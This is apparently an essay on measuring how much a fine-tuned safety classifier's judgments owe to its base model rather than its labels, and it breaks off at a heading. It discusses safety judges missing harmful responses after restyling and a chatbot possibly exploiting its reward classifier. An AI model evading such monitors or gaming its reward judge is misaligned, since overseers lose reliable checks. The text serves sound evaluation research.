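# How much of a fine-tuned safety classifier's judgment comes from its base model rather than its labels

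## What a safety classifier gets from its base model and what it gets from its labels

A safety classifier, also called a "guard model" or "guardrail", is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The text may be a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots to block harmful exchanges. Researchers also use them to estimate how often other models produce harmful output, and in this role the classifier acts as a safety judge.

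Most current safety classifiers are fine-tuned language models. Developers start with an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on example texts that people or other models have marked harmful or harmless. "Labels" here means both the marks and the texts. The classifier's verdict on a new prompt therefore depends on both the base model's original training and the labels. The labels express a written safety policy that people can inspect. The base model's original training had other aims, and the classifier's developers often did not run it themselves.

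### From language model to safety classifier

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts a neural network's weights, the very large set of numbers its behaviour depends on, until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Nobody marks anything as harmful at this stage, but the weights still come to encode a great deal about weapons, fraud and insults, and about the words that usually appear near mentions of them. Each complete training, called a pretraining run, begins from random weights and takes the text in a random order, so two runs on the same text produce different base models.

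Many developers add a second stage, instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good answers, often including refusals of dangerous requests. An instruction-tuned base model may therefore already separate harmful from harmless requests in some way before fine-tuning on the classifier's labels.

Fine-tuning on labelled harm data comes last. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described a method that many later systems follow. They took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected and generated responses with one of Meta's own models. Meta's red team, which attacks models to find faults, then labelled each prompt and each response safe or unsafe and assigned it a category of harm. Three quarters of the resulting 13,997 annotated prompts and responses were used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion weights, and the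 rest were used for evaluation. The fine-tuning took 500 small steps, about one pass through the data. That is very little training compared with pretraining, so most of what the finished classifier encodes about language must come from pretraining.

Chance also affects fine-tuning through the seed, a random number that sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A developer can vary the base model, the labels or the seed while holding the other two fixed. For example, the classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) always starts from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but it has versions for three different labelled datasets, and every experiment uses three seeds.

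The best-known classifiers are built on a small number of model families. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard among the widely used ones, and the list in *TRACE* (2026) consists mostly of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used Mistral 7B for *WildGuard*. The base models differ in how much training they had already received. Llama Guard 3's base was only pretrained, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, while Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) and the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) both start from instruction-tuned models. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* starts from the instruction-tuned version of Llama Guard 3's base. Aegis-Guard, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), starts from the first Llama Guard, which was already a safety classifier.

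| Safety classifier | Base model | State of the base model | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | pretrained only | the first Llama Guard's English data, plus further human and synthetic data |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B v0.3 | pretrained only | 86,759 items, largely synthetic, with GPT-4 checking labels |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | instruction-tuned | 10,500 mostly synthetic texts, three human raters each, before a later expansion |
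| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3 (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | instruction-tuned | over 1.19 million samples, with labels from people and from Qwen models |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | NVIDIA's selection of datasets, under its own harm categories |
| Aegis-Guard | Llama Guard | already a safety classifier | the Aegis content safety dataset |

The last column shows why it is hard to separate the base model's influence from that of the labels. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on labels for unannotated texts, with a small set of human annotations as the reference, and another Qwen model later helped correct errors. If the classifier shares a quirk with Qwen3, the quirk could come from the starting weights or from the labels. ShieldGemma has a milder form of this problem. People supplied its labels, but an earlier Gemma model helped choose which texts they saw,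 favouring those it was least certain about.

### How the classifier produces a verdict

Before a language model outputs anything, it converts the text into a long list of numbers called the final hidden state, written h below. The two common classifier designs differ in how they turn h into a verdict.

In one design the developers attach a new output layer. In its simplest form the layer multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total z through the sigmoid function:

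p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·h + c

The result p lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the text is harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar design for OpenAI's moderation classifier, which replaces the last layer of a pretrained GPT model with eight small networks, one for each category of harm. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard also has new output layers, which score a response token by token while a chatbot is still writing it. They use the softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two classes.

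The other design keeps the language model's own output layer and asks for a word. Llama Guard's input contains a list of harm categories, the conversation and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each of those answers is a single token, so the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token can serve as the score. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a stated rule, and computes

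p = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the word, and T and α are settings that adjust how extreme the scores are. With T = 1 and α = 0, the formula reduces to the sigmoid of LL(Yes) − LL(No).

A classifier with a new output layer and one that answers "Yes" or "No" share most of their mathematics, but the weights for their last step come from different places. A new output layer usually starts from random values, which depend on the fine-tuning seed. The weights for "Yes" and "No" come from the base model and already reflect what it learned about those words in pretraining.

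A classifier's score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold above which the classifier flags a text. Developers often choose this threshold, called the operating point, to give a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Moving the threshold changes how many texts the classifier flags but not how it ranks them.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

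Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts with harmful intent and 1,000 harmless ones. All the harmful prompts contain alarming vocabulary, such as words for weapons, poisons or killing, and none of the harmless prompts do. A classifier that flags harmful intent and one that flags alarming vocabulary would both score 100% on this collection. Holding back 400 of the prompts for validation would not show which rule a classifier had learned, because intent and vocabulary also coincide in those prompts.

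The rules part on prompts of a kind the collection lacks:

| Prompt | Right verdict | "Flag the intent" | "Flag the vocabulary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer asks how to kill a frozen process | harmless | passes | flags |
| A victim of threats asks how to record them, quoting the violent wording, for a court | harmless | passes | flags |
| Someone asks, in friendly everyday words, how to read a former partner's messages unnoticed | harmful | flags | passes |
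| Someone politely asks how to get a confused relative to sign away their savings | harmful | flags | passes |

One rule gets all four right and the other gets all four wrong, after identical scores in validation.

Two yes-or-no cues make four kinds of prompt, and the labels cover only the prompts with both cues and the prompts with neither. A rule can either flag or allow each of the remaining two kinds, so four rules get a perfect score: the two already described, "flag if either cue is present", and "flag only if both are". Adding a third cue that always coincides with the first two, such as an impatient tone, raises the number of perfect rules to 64.

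Real training sets are less tidy, and developers try to break up such coincidences. Rao and colleagues added harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The training data for a recent open classifier built on Qwen3.5, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), goes further by pairing each harmful subcategory with harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming words but change the intent. In the toy example, such pairs eliminate the rules "flag the vocabulary" and "flag if either cue is present", but not "flag only if both are present". A classifier that learned this last rule would still pass every mildly worded harmful request, and correcting it takes labelled examples of such requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) discusses a closely related confusion between how plainly a request states its aim and what it asks for. The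 paper treats this as shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer.

Sometimes the labels are at fault. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could mark the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, and noted that 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were labelled harmful. Those examples push any base model towards the same mistake. The toy collection, by contrast, gives no reason to prefer vocabulary over intent, or the reverse.

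### Why the starting weights influence the choice

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the classifier's scores are from the labels, averaged over only the labelled examples. Two settings of the weights that give the same scores on those examples have the same loss, even if they give very different scores on other inputs. Which setting training reaches depends on where the weights start and how the training procedure changes them.

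A small calculation shows the mechanism. Let I be +1 for harmful intent and −1 for harmless intent, and let V be +1 for alarming vocabulary and −1 for mild vocabulary. Suppose the base model's hidden state contains both cues, intent with strength a and vocabulary with strength b, so that h = (a·I, b·V). The developers add an output layer with two weights, both starting at zero, and train only that layer. In the toy collection I and V always agree with the label. Each training step therefore increases the first weight in proportion to a and the second in proportion to b. After any number of steps the weights are G·a and G·b, for some positive number G, and the score is

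z = G·(a²·I + b²·V)

with a flag whenever z is above zero.

If a base model has a = 2 and b = 1, z is 5G or −5G on the training prompts, always on the correct side. On a politely worded harmful request, where I = +1 and V = −1, z is 3G and the classifier flags the request. If the base model instead has a = 1 and b = 2, z is still 5G or −5G on the training prompts, but it is −3G on the polite request, so the classifier doesn't flag it. The labels and training procedure are the same in both cases. The verdict changes because the second base model represents vocabulary more strongly than intent.

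The random seed also affects the score. If the two new weights start at small random values r and s instead of zero, the polite request scores a·r − b·s + G·(a² − b²). When one cue is clearly stronger in the base model, the last term comes to dominate as training proceeds. When a = b, the last term is zero and the seed alone determines the verdict. Real fine-tuning usually changes the hidden state as well, and a real hidden state holds far more than two cues, so this calculation can't be used to estimate how large either influence is in practice.

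The example illustrates underspecification, in which the training data and the validation score leave several different classifiers equally acceptable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularized the term for trained models in general in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They credit Marx and colleagues with the related idea of predictive multiplicity, in which models of about equal accuracy give conflicting verdicts on the same item. Underspecification is a property of the data and the training procedure, and it shows up as predictive multiplicity when two of the acceptable classifiers disagree on a prompt like those in the table. Such disagreements should be most common off-distribution, on prompts that differ in source, style or topic from those used in training and validation.

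### What depends on it

Some influence from the base model is useful, because no set of labels could teach a classifier what every word means. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* credits Qwen3's multilingual pretraining for good performance in languages with few labelled examples. Meta warns that pretraining data may also limit Llama Guard 3's judgments where they require common sense, knowledge of other languages or wide coverage of the policy.

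A company that blocks content can no longer rely on its written policy to determine who gets blocked. If it keeps the same policy but moves to a newer base model, fine-tunes it on the same labels and gets the same validation score, the new classifier may still refuse prompts from journalists, security staff or victims of abuse that the old one accepted. It may also let through some carefully worded harmful requests that the old one blocked. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models behind Llama Guard 3, acknowledges that adding safeguards increases refusals of harmless prompts. Which harmless prompts are refused depends on the rule the classifier has learned.

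The same ambiguity affects published safety scores. Suppose two safety judges with equal validation scores each rate the same 1,000 chatbot responses. Both flag 40 as harmful, and the first also flags another 60 that the second passes. The published rate of harmful responses would be 10% with the first judge and 4% with the second, and the publisher couldn't use validation scores to choose between them.

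A classifier's verdicts can also shape other models. When the Qwen team trained a chatbot to be safer, they gave higher rewards to responses that Qwen3Guard judged safe. Any preference that Qwen3Guard took from its base model then becomes part of the chatbot's training signal. The team did not rely on Qwen3Guard to evaluate the chatbot, because the chatbot might have learned to exploit it. They instead used WildGuard and a large Qwen3 model, which comes from the same family as Qwen3Guard.

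## Defining the base model's share as a measurable quantity

We can measure how much a base model contributes to a classifier's judgments by changing the base model and recording how the judgments change. No statistic computed from a single classifier can replace that comparison. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists. A common reliability statistic was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it mostly reflected the answers and checklists. The experiment used one judge with one prompt, so the data contained no variation due to the judge alone. Similarly, a single safety classifier's base model and labels stay the same however many prompts it scores, so its scores can't be used to separate their influences.

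### Splitting the variation between base model and labels

The smallest useful experiment has two base models, A and B, and two label sets, 1 and 2. Fine-tuning each base model on each label set gives four kinds of classifier: A1, A2, B1 and B2. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds gives several classifiers of each kind.

Let y(b, l, s, x) be the score that a classifier with base model b, label set l and seed s gives to prompt x. To begin with, turn the scores into verdicts and average over the prompts, so that y(b, l, s) is the classifier's flag rate, the share of test prompts it flags. Then

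y(b, l, s) = m + B(b) + L(l) + I(b, l) + N(b, l, s)

Here m is the average flag rate of all the classifiers. B(b) is the main effect of the base model, which is the average flag rate of the classifiers built on b, across both label sets, minus m. L(l) is the corresponding effect of the labels. I(b, l) is the interaction, which is what remains of a combination's average after subtracting m and the two main effects. It differs from zero when changing the labels shifts the flag rate more for one base model than for the other. N is the deviation due to the seed.

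If every combination has the same number of classifiers, the variance of the flag rates is the sum of the variances of the four terms. The base share is the variance of B divided by that sum.

The following flag rates are invented. Suppose that each is an average over so many seeds that N has practically vanished.

| | Label set 1 | Label set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
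| Base model B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The base models' averages lie 0.20 above and below the overall average of 0.55, which gives a squared effect of 0.04 per cell. The label sets' averages lie 0.10 above and below it, which gives 0.01. For A1 the main effects predict 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.85, but the actual rate is 0.80. The predictions are off by 0.05 in every cell, so the interaction contributes 0.0025. The total is 0.0525, of which the base model accounts for 76%, the labels for 19% and the interaction for 5%.

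The definition of the base model's share determines whether some of the 5% counts towards it. That part of the variation arises only when base models and labels both vary, so it seems best to report it separately.

Real experiments have few seeds per cell, so noise between seeds inflates the other figures. Suppose the flag rate has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds and the researchers train only one classifier per cell. Noise then adds an average of 0.0025 to each of the base, label and interaction figures, so an interaction as large as the one in the table could appear where none exists. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, where they split the variance of BERT models' answers between the pretraining run and the fine-tuning seed. The seed accounted for more of the variance. To correct for noise, they estimated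 how much remained in each pretraining run's average and subtracted it from the raw variance between runs.

Such a subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits the variance of scores from language-model judges, follows the usual convention of setting negative estimates to zero. A zero obtained this way means the effect was small relative to the noise, and a larger experiment might still detect it.

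### How often, which prompts and which topics

A flag rate doesn't show which prompts a classifier flags. Including prompts in the equation adds a term X(x) for how harmful the classifiers rate prompt x on average, and a term BX(b, x) for how much base model b raises or lowers the score of that prompt in particular. The labels have a matching term. A large B means the base model changes how often the classifier flags, while a large BX means it changes which prompts are flagged. Averaging BX over all the prompts on one topic shows whether the base model raises or lowers scores on that topic in particular.

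These effects can come apart. The table below compares four invented classifiers on 1,000 prompts, half about medicine and half about politics.

| Classifier | Medical prompts flagged | Political prompts flagged | Flags shared with P | Disagreement with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| Q | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| R | 50 | 50 | 20 | 16% |
| S | 90 | 10 | 60 | 8% |

Q flags everything that P flags and 100 more prompts. If P scored those prompts just under its threshold, lowering the threshold would remove the difference. No change of threshold would make P agree with R, which flags equally often but mostly flags different prompts. S is the only one that treats the two topics differently, flagging medical prompts nine times as often as political ones. An auditor who looked only at overall disagreement would miss this and rank S as the closest match to P, because S disagrees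 with P less than Q and R do.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, measured a split of this kind outside safety. Seven language models from different developers scored 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures, using the same definitions and instructions. On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from some calls scoring higher than others across the models, 33.4% from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and 32.2% from individual models scoring particular calls higher or lower than those two patterns would predict. Averaging the seven models' scores made the ranking of calls acceptably reliable for ten of the thirteen measures, but made the level of the scores acceptably reliable for only five.

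The models in that experiment received instructions but no common fine-tuning, and they differed in everything their developers had done to them, so the percentages don't estimate a base share for safety classifiers. The differences between measures probably matter more here. The calls accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores, 13% in integrity scores, and only 4% when the models counted specific expressions by an explicit rule, even though one would expect the most agreement on that task. A base share for one category of harm may therefore be a poor guide to another, and a detailed written policy won't necessarily make classifiers agree.

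### Counting disagreements

Variance shares need a full grid of classifiers. With only a few classifiers, researchers can count conflicting verdicts instead. For two classifiers f and g, the pairwise disagreement is

D(f, g) = (number of prompts on which f and g give different verdicts) / (number of prompts)

For a larger set of classifiers, we can also measure ambiguity, the share of prompts on which at least two of them conflict. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced this measure in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, along with discrepancy, the largest share of verdicts that could change if a developer replaced the chosen classifier with a single competitor of nearly equal accuracy. In data on criminal reoffending, they found a competitor that was only 1% less accurate than the best classifier but conflicted with its predictions for over 17% of people. At least one such competitor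 changed the prediction for 44% of people.

Marx and colleagues compared simple linear classifiers trained on the same data, and their definitions assume that all the models are of one type. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) drop that restriction in *Systemizing Multiplicity*. They count any two models as competitors if the models perform similarly on every measure the developer cares about, so classifiers with different base models can qualify.

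Marx and colleagues could search all the competing models for linear classifiers. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that such a search is infeasible for neural networks and uses a sample of 100 models instead. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) also uses pools of 100, varying one source of randomness at a time. In its small networks for tabular and image data, changing the starting weights often produced more ambiguity than changing the order of the data, even though fewer of the resulting models came close to the best accuracy. The number of good models is therefore a poor proxy for how much their predictions conflict.

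A sample of classifiers can miss conflicts but can't add any, so its ambiguity is a lower limit that rises as the sample grows. Suppose each classifier independently has a 95% chance of flagging each prompt in a test set. Two classifiers would conflict on 9.5% of the prompts, while ambiguity would be about 40% with ten classifiers and over 99% with a hundred. Ambiguity is therefore comparable only between sets of the same size, whereas average pairwise disagreement doesn't grow with the number of classifiers.

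Comparing verdicts can also exaggerate small differences in score and hide large ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a conflict, but a change from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore redefines ambiguity and discrepancy for scores, counting a conflict whenever the score changes by at least a chosen amount.

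Another way to compare scores is to correlate them across prompts, which ignores any constant difference in level. Seed noise lowers the correlation, however. Suppose two classifiers built on A from the same labels, with different seeds, have scores that correlate at 0.80, and the same is true of B. A correlation of 0.80 between a classifier built on A and one built on B would then be no evidence of a difference between the base models. The standard correction, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses in an analysis of language-model judges, is

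corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r_A × r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the reliabilities, here the correlations between seeds for each base model. An observed correlation of 0.72 between A and B would become 0.90 after correction. That leaves a modest difference in ranking for the base models to explain.

The reliabilities are themselves uncertain when there are few seeds or prompts. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, developed a cautious way to calculate that uncertainty because the usual methods do badly in small samples. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the plain formula to two measures computed on a standard image collection and got impossible correlations, beyond 1, in 70 of the 100 image classes. The paper's safer procedure corrects only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence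 ranges to avoid overcorrecting.

### What validation accuracy rules out

A high validation score does limit disagreement on the validation prompts. When two classifiers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the number of errors the two make between them. With error rates e_f and e_g,

D(f, g) ≤ e_f + e_g

and if both error rates equal e, the limit is 2e. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can disagree on up to 10% of the validation items. Marx and colleagues proved a version for a classifier with error rate e and competitors that may be slightly worse, in which the limit is 2e plus the permitted difference. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives the link from the triangle inequality, treating the correct labels and each classifier's verdicts as points and the number of mismatches as the distance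 between them.

How close two classifiers come to the limit depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

D(f, g) = e_f + e_g − 2 × (share of items that both get wrong)

Two binary classifiers with the same error rate disagree most when they share no mistakes. Marx and colleagues gave a toy case with 100 data points and four equally good linear classifiers, where each misclassifies 25 points and any two disagree on 50. Two 95% accurate classifiers would disagree on 9.5% of items if their mistakes were independent.

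Real classifiers usually share many mistakes. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, mid-sized BERT models got about 19% of items wrong when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two such models could therefore have disagreed on up to about 37% of items, but models that differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed on 8.5%. Low disagreement doesn't show that the shared verdicts are right. Two classifiers may make the same mistake because an item is hard, its label is wrong, or they have the same base model.

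The limit applies to the validation set as a whole, so it does little to restrict disagreement on a rare topic. With 2,000 validation prompts, a 10% limit allows 200 disagreements. If only 60 of the prompts concern medication, the classifiers could disagree on all 60 and still meet the limit.

Off-distribution, the validation score sets no limit. The inequality still holds for any set of prompts that has correct labels, but it requires the error rates on the new prompts, which a validation score doesn't measure. For example, the rules "flag the intent" and "flag the vocabulary" had a limit of zero in validation but disagreed on all four unfamiliar prompts.

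### Why the share changes with the experiment

Suppose the invented grid keeps base models A and B but uses two label sets that differ more, one written for a strict policy and one for a lenient policy. The new flag rates are 0.90 for A1, 0.60 for A2, 0.60 for B1 and 0.10 for B2. The averages for A and B are still 0.75 and 0.35, so the base effect is still 0.04 per cell. The label effect rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the interaction remains 0.0025. The base share is 0.04 / 0.0825, or 48%, down from 76%, although the base effect hasn't changed.

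Two nearly identical label sets would push the base model's share towards 100%, and two nearly identical base models would push it towards zero. If the total includes variation between prompts, adding many obviously harmful and obviously harmless prompts also lowers the share. Similarly, in Zhu's simulations, reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same judge error rate of 4.72%, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A base share therefore means little unless the paper states which base models, label sets and prompts were used.

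Heritability, the proportion of a trait's variation within a population that goes with genetic differences, has the same problem. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay, called this kind of analysis "local" because the result depends on the genes and environments present. A trait can be 100% heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change of environment. Similarly, a base share of 76% wouldn't show that relabelling is futile.

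Lewontin also warned against assuming that removing one source of variation reduces the total. The first invented grid is a counterexample. If every developer adopted label set 2, the flag rates would be 0.70 and 0.20, and the variance would rise from 0.0525 to 0.0625, even though the labels would no longer vary and the interaction was only 5% of the original total. Adopting label set 1 would instead reduce the variance to 0.0225.

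Lewontin preferred to report what each genotype produces in each environment, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. For classifiers, this means publishing the rate for every combination of base model and labels alongside the shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry reports the objection that such a table is almost impossible to compile for complex human traits. The objection is weaker for classifiers, because researchers with access to the base models and labels can train the missing combinations. The entry also describes philosophers who defend heritability against Lewontin. The dispute is partly about whether interactions are large enough to matter, and a complete table shows how large they are for the base models and label sets it covers.

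Comparisons of classifiers that companies have already released are harder to interpret, because base models and labels are often correlated. For example, Qwen models helped label the data for Qwen3Guard. Genes and environments can be correlated in the same way. In the encyclopedia entry's example, tall, athletic children get more basketball coaching, and a careless analyst attributes the effect of the coaching to their genes. Cross-tuning, or fine-tuning each of several base models on each of several datasets, removes this correlation because every base model is trained on every label set.

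### What one can ask about a single verdict

A base share of 76% does not mean that the base model supplied 76% of the decision to block a particular prompt. Lewontin illustrated the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no percentage describes what each contributed. The statistician Ronald Fisher raised the same objection in 1918, when the method was new. He rejected "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" because they confuse individuals with populations (quoted in Bourrat, 2022).

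To measure the base model's effect on a single verdict, one can ask whether the verdict would change if developers replaced base model A with base model B and kept the same labels and training procedure. Since the random seed can also change the verdict, the answer should compare the probability of a flag under each base model. If nine out of ten classifiers built on A flag the prompt and two out of ten built on B do, switching from A to B lowers the estimated probability from 0.9 to 0.2. This result applies only to that switch, and a third base model might leave the probability at 0.9.

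We can ask the same question about the labels, but the base model's share and the labels' share need not add up to the whole verdict. Suppose A1 flags a prompt and the other three kinds of classifier pass it. Changing either the base model or the labels alone would reverse A1's verdict, so each seems fully responsible. If every kind except B2 flags the prompt, neither change alone would reverse A1's verdict, so neither the base model nor the labels seem responsible.

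This question matters more than the share to someone whose prompt a classifier has blocked. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about automated hiring, where the choice between equally accurate models may look unimportant on average and still severely affect one applicant.

The counterfactual also has to specify the threshold. If the classifier built on B keeps A's threshold, the comparison includes the effect of any general tendency of B to give higher or lower scores. Setting a new threshold for B that gives the same false positive rate removes most of that effect, so the comparison mainly measures how differently the two classifiers rank this prompt against others.

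## Choosing test prompts that the labels do not settle

Two classifiers with high validation scores can disagree on only a small share of prompts like those in the validation set. To see what the base model contributes, researchers need other prompts that the labels do not settle. D'Amour and colleagues showed how to build such tests for many kinds of machine learning, and most of their method carries over to harm data.

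### What a stress test measures

A new test shows underspecification only if models with about the same error on held-out data from the training source behave differently on it. A general drop in accuracy is not enough, because training data that reward the wrong rule, like the "all immigrants" examples that Markov and colleagues found, can give every model the same fault.

A stress test checks a stated expectation about a model's behaviour that the validation score doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues used three types:

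- A stratified test splits the ordinary test set by some feature, such as patients' skin type, and compares performance between the groups.
- A shifted test uses data from a different source, or data that researchers have altered in a known way.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an individual example and checks whether the output responds as it should.

In their image experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. Each copy got about 76% of the usual test set right, and pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 16% of the images. On ObjectNet, a shifted test set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions, average disagreement was 51%. They also tested 30 copies of a stronger model that shared one set of pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning. Disagreement among these copies rose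 from 6% on the usual test set to 25% on ObjectNet.

Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects. On ordinary images of the object types that ObjectNet covers, disagreement was already 25% for ResNet-50 and 9% for the stronger model. Accuracy on ObjectNet was also much lower, at 26% and 52%, which makes more disagreement possible. But accuracy there hardly varied between copies, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, so comparing only their accuracy, even on the stress test, would have missed most of the disagreement.

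The language experiments are closer to safety classifiers because they varied the base model. The researchers pretrained BERT, an older language model, five times on the same text and fine-tuned each of the five base models 20 times. On one task, scoring how similar two sentences are, all 100 resulting models had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human scores. A contrastive test then compared a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The correlation between the difference in similarity and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models that did better on the tasks were not noticeably more or less prone to the stereotype.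 Another 100 models, fine-tuned for logical inference between sentences, varied in a similar way on a test called HANS.

The paper also gives F statistics of 9.66 and 7.91 for the two gender measures, which compare variation between pretraining runs with variation within them. With 20 fine-tunings per run, (F − 1)/20 estimates the ratio of between-run to within-run variance, so the pretraining run would account for about 30% and 26% of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate. All five used the same text and design, so base models from different developers could easily differ more.

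### Stress tests for harm data

A stratified test of safety classifiers takes little extra work because the labels already exist. Researchers tag the validation prompts by topic, language or category of harm and compare the classifiers' verdicts within each group. However, results vary more by chance in small groups. D'Amour and colleagues had to account for this when they compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and found that accuracy varied unusually widely between copies on two skin types. They shuffled the skin-type tags many times to see how much accuracy varied in random groups of the same size. Chance could easily explain the variation for one skin type (p = 0.29) but not so easily for the other (p = 0.03). The same check works with topic tags. Still, the prompts in a stratified test come from the same source as the training data, so the labels have settled most of them.

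In a contrastive test, researchers can change the wording of a request but not its intent, and the verdict should stay the same. They can also keep the alarming words but make the intent harmless, which should change the verdict. Karne uses the first kind of test, comparing requests that state their aim more or less plainly.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran a test of the first kind on chatbot responses. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses in three styles without changing their meaning. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave 99% to 100% of the rewritten responses the same labels. Four safety judges then rated the original and rewritten responses. The table shows the judges' mistakes on the originals and on the style they handled worst.

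| Safety judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, restyled | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The HarmBench judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, had the largest change. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. With only 50 harmful responses, that means it missed 12 more.

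WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are more useful for studying the effect of base models, because they were about equally accurate throughout. WildGuard got 93 of the original responses and 91 of the restyled ones right, and Llama Guard 3 got 92 and 90. But the change of style made WildGuard more lenient and Llama Guard 3 stricter. WildGuard went from flagging 55 responses to flagging 47, while Llama Guard 3 went from 54 to 58, so they must have disagreed on at least 11 of the restyled responses. The two judges differ in both base model and labels, so this experiment can't show which caused the split, but running the same test on cross-tuned classifiers could.

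Safety judges also face shifted data whenever researchers use them to evaluate a new chatbot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines three sources of shift: the chatbot that wrote the response, the attack that elicited it, and the topic of the request. The study used four chatbots, five attack methods and 100 harmful requests, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, on average did only slightly better than guessing. The shifts also interacted. On requests without an attack, the HarmBench judge correctly judged as few as 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B, but up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A judge's accuracy on one chatbot is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

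These figures don't apply to all chatbot responses, because people labelled only those that a fifth judge had flagged. This left out the plain refusals, which most judges would presumably have classified correctly. Only 22% of the labelled responses were harmful. Selecting prompts this way efficiently finds cases that the labels don't settle, but it over-represents the selecting judge's false alarms, so any classifier that shares that judge's base model or labels will probably look worse than it should. When comparing base models, it is safer to choose prompts without using any of the classifiers, or to use each classifier to choose an equal number.

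### Hold out whole sources

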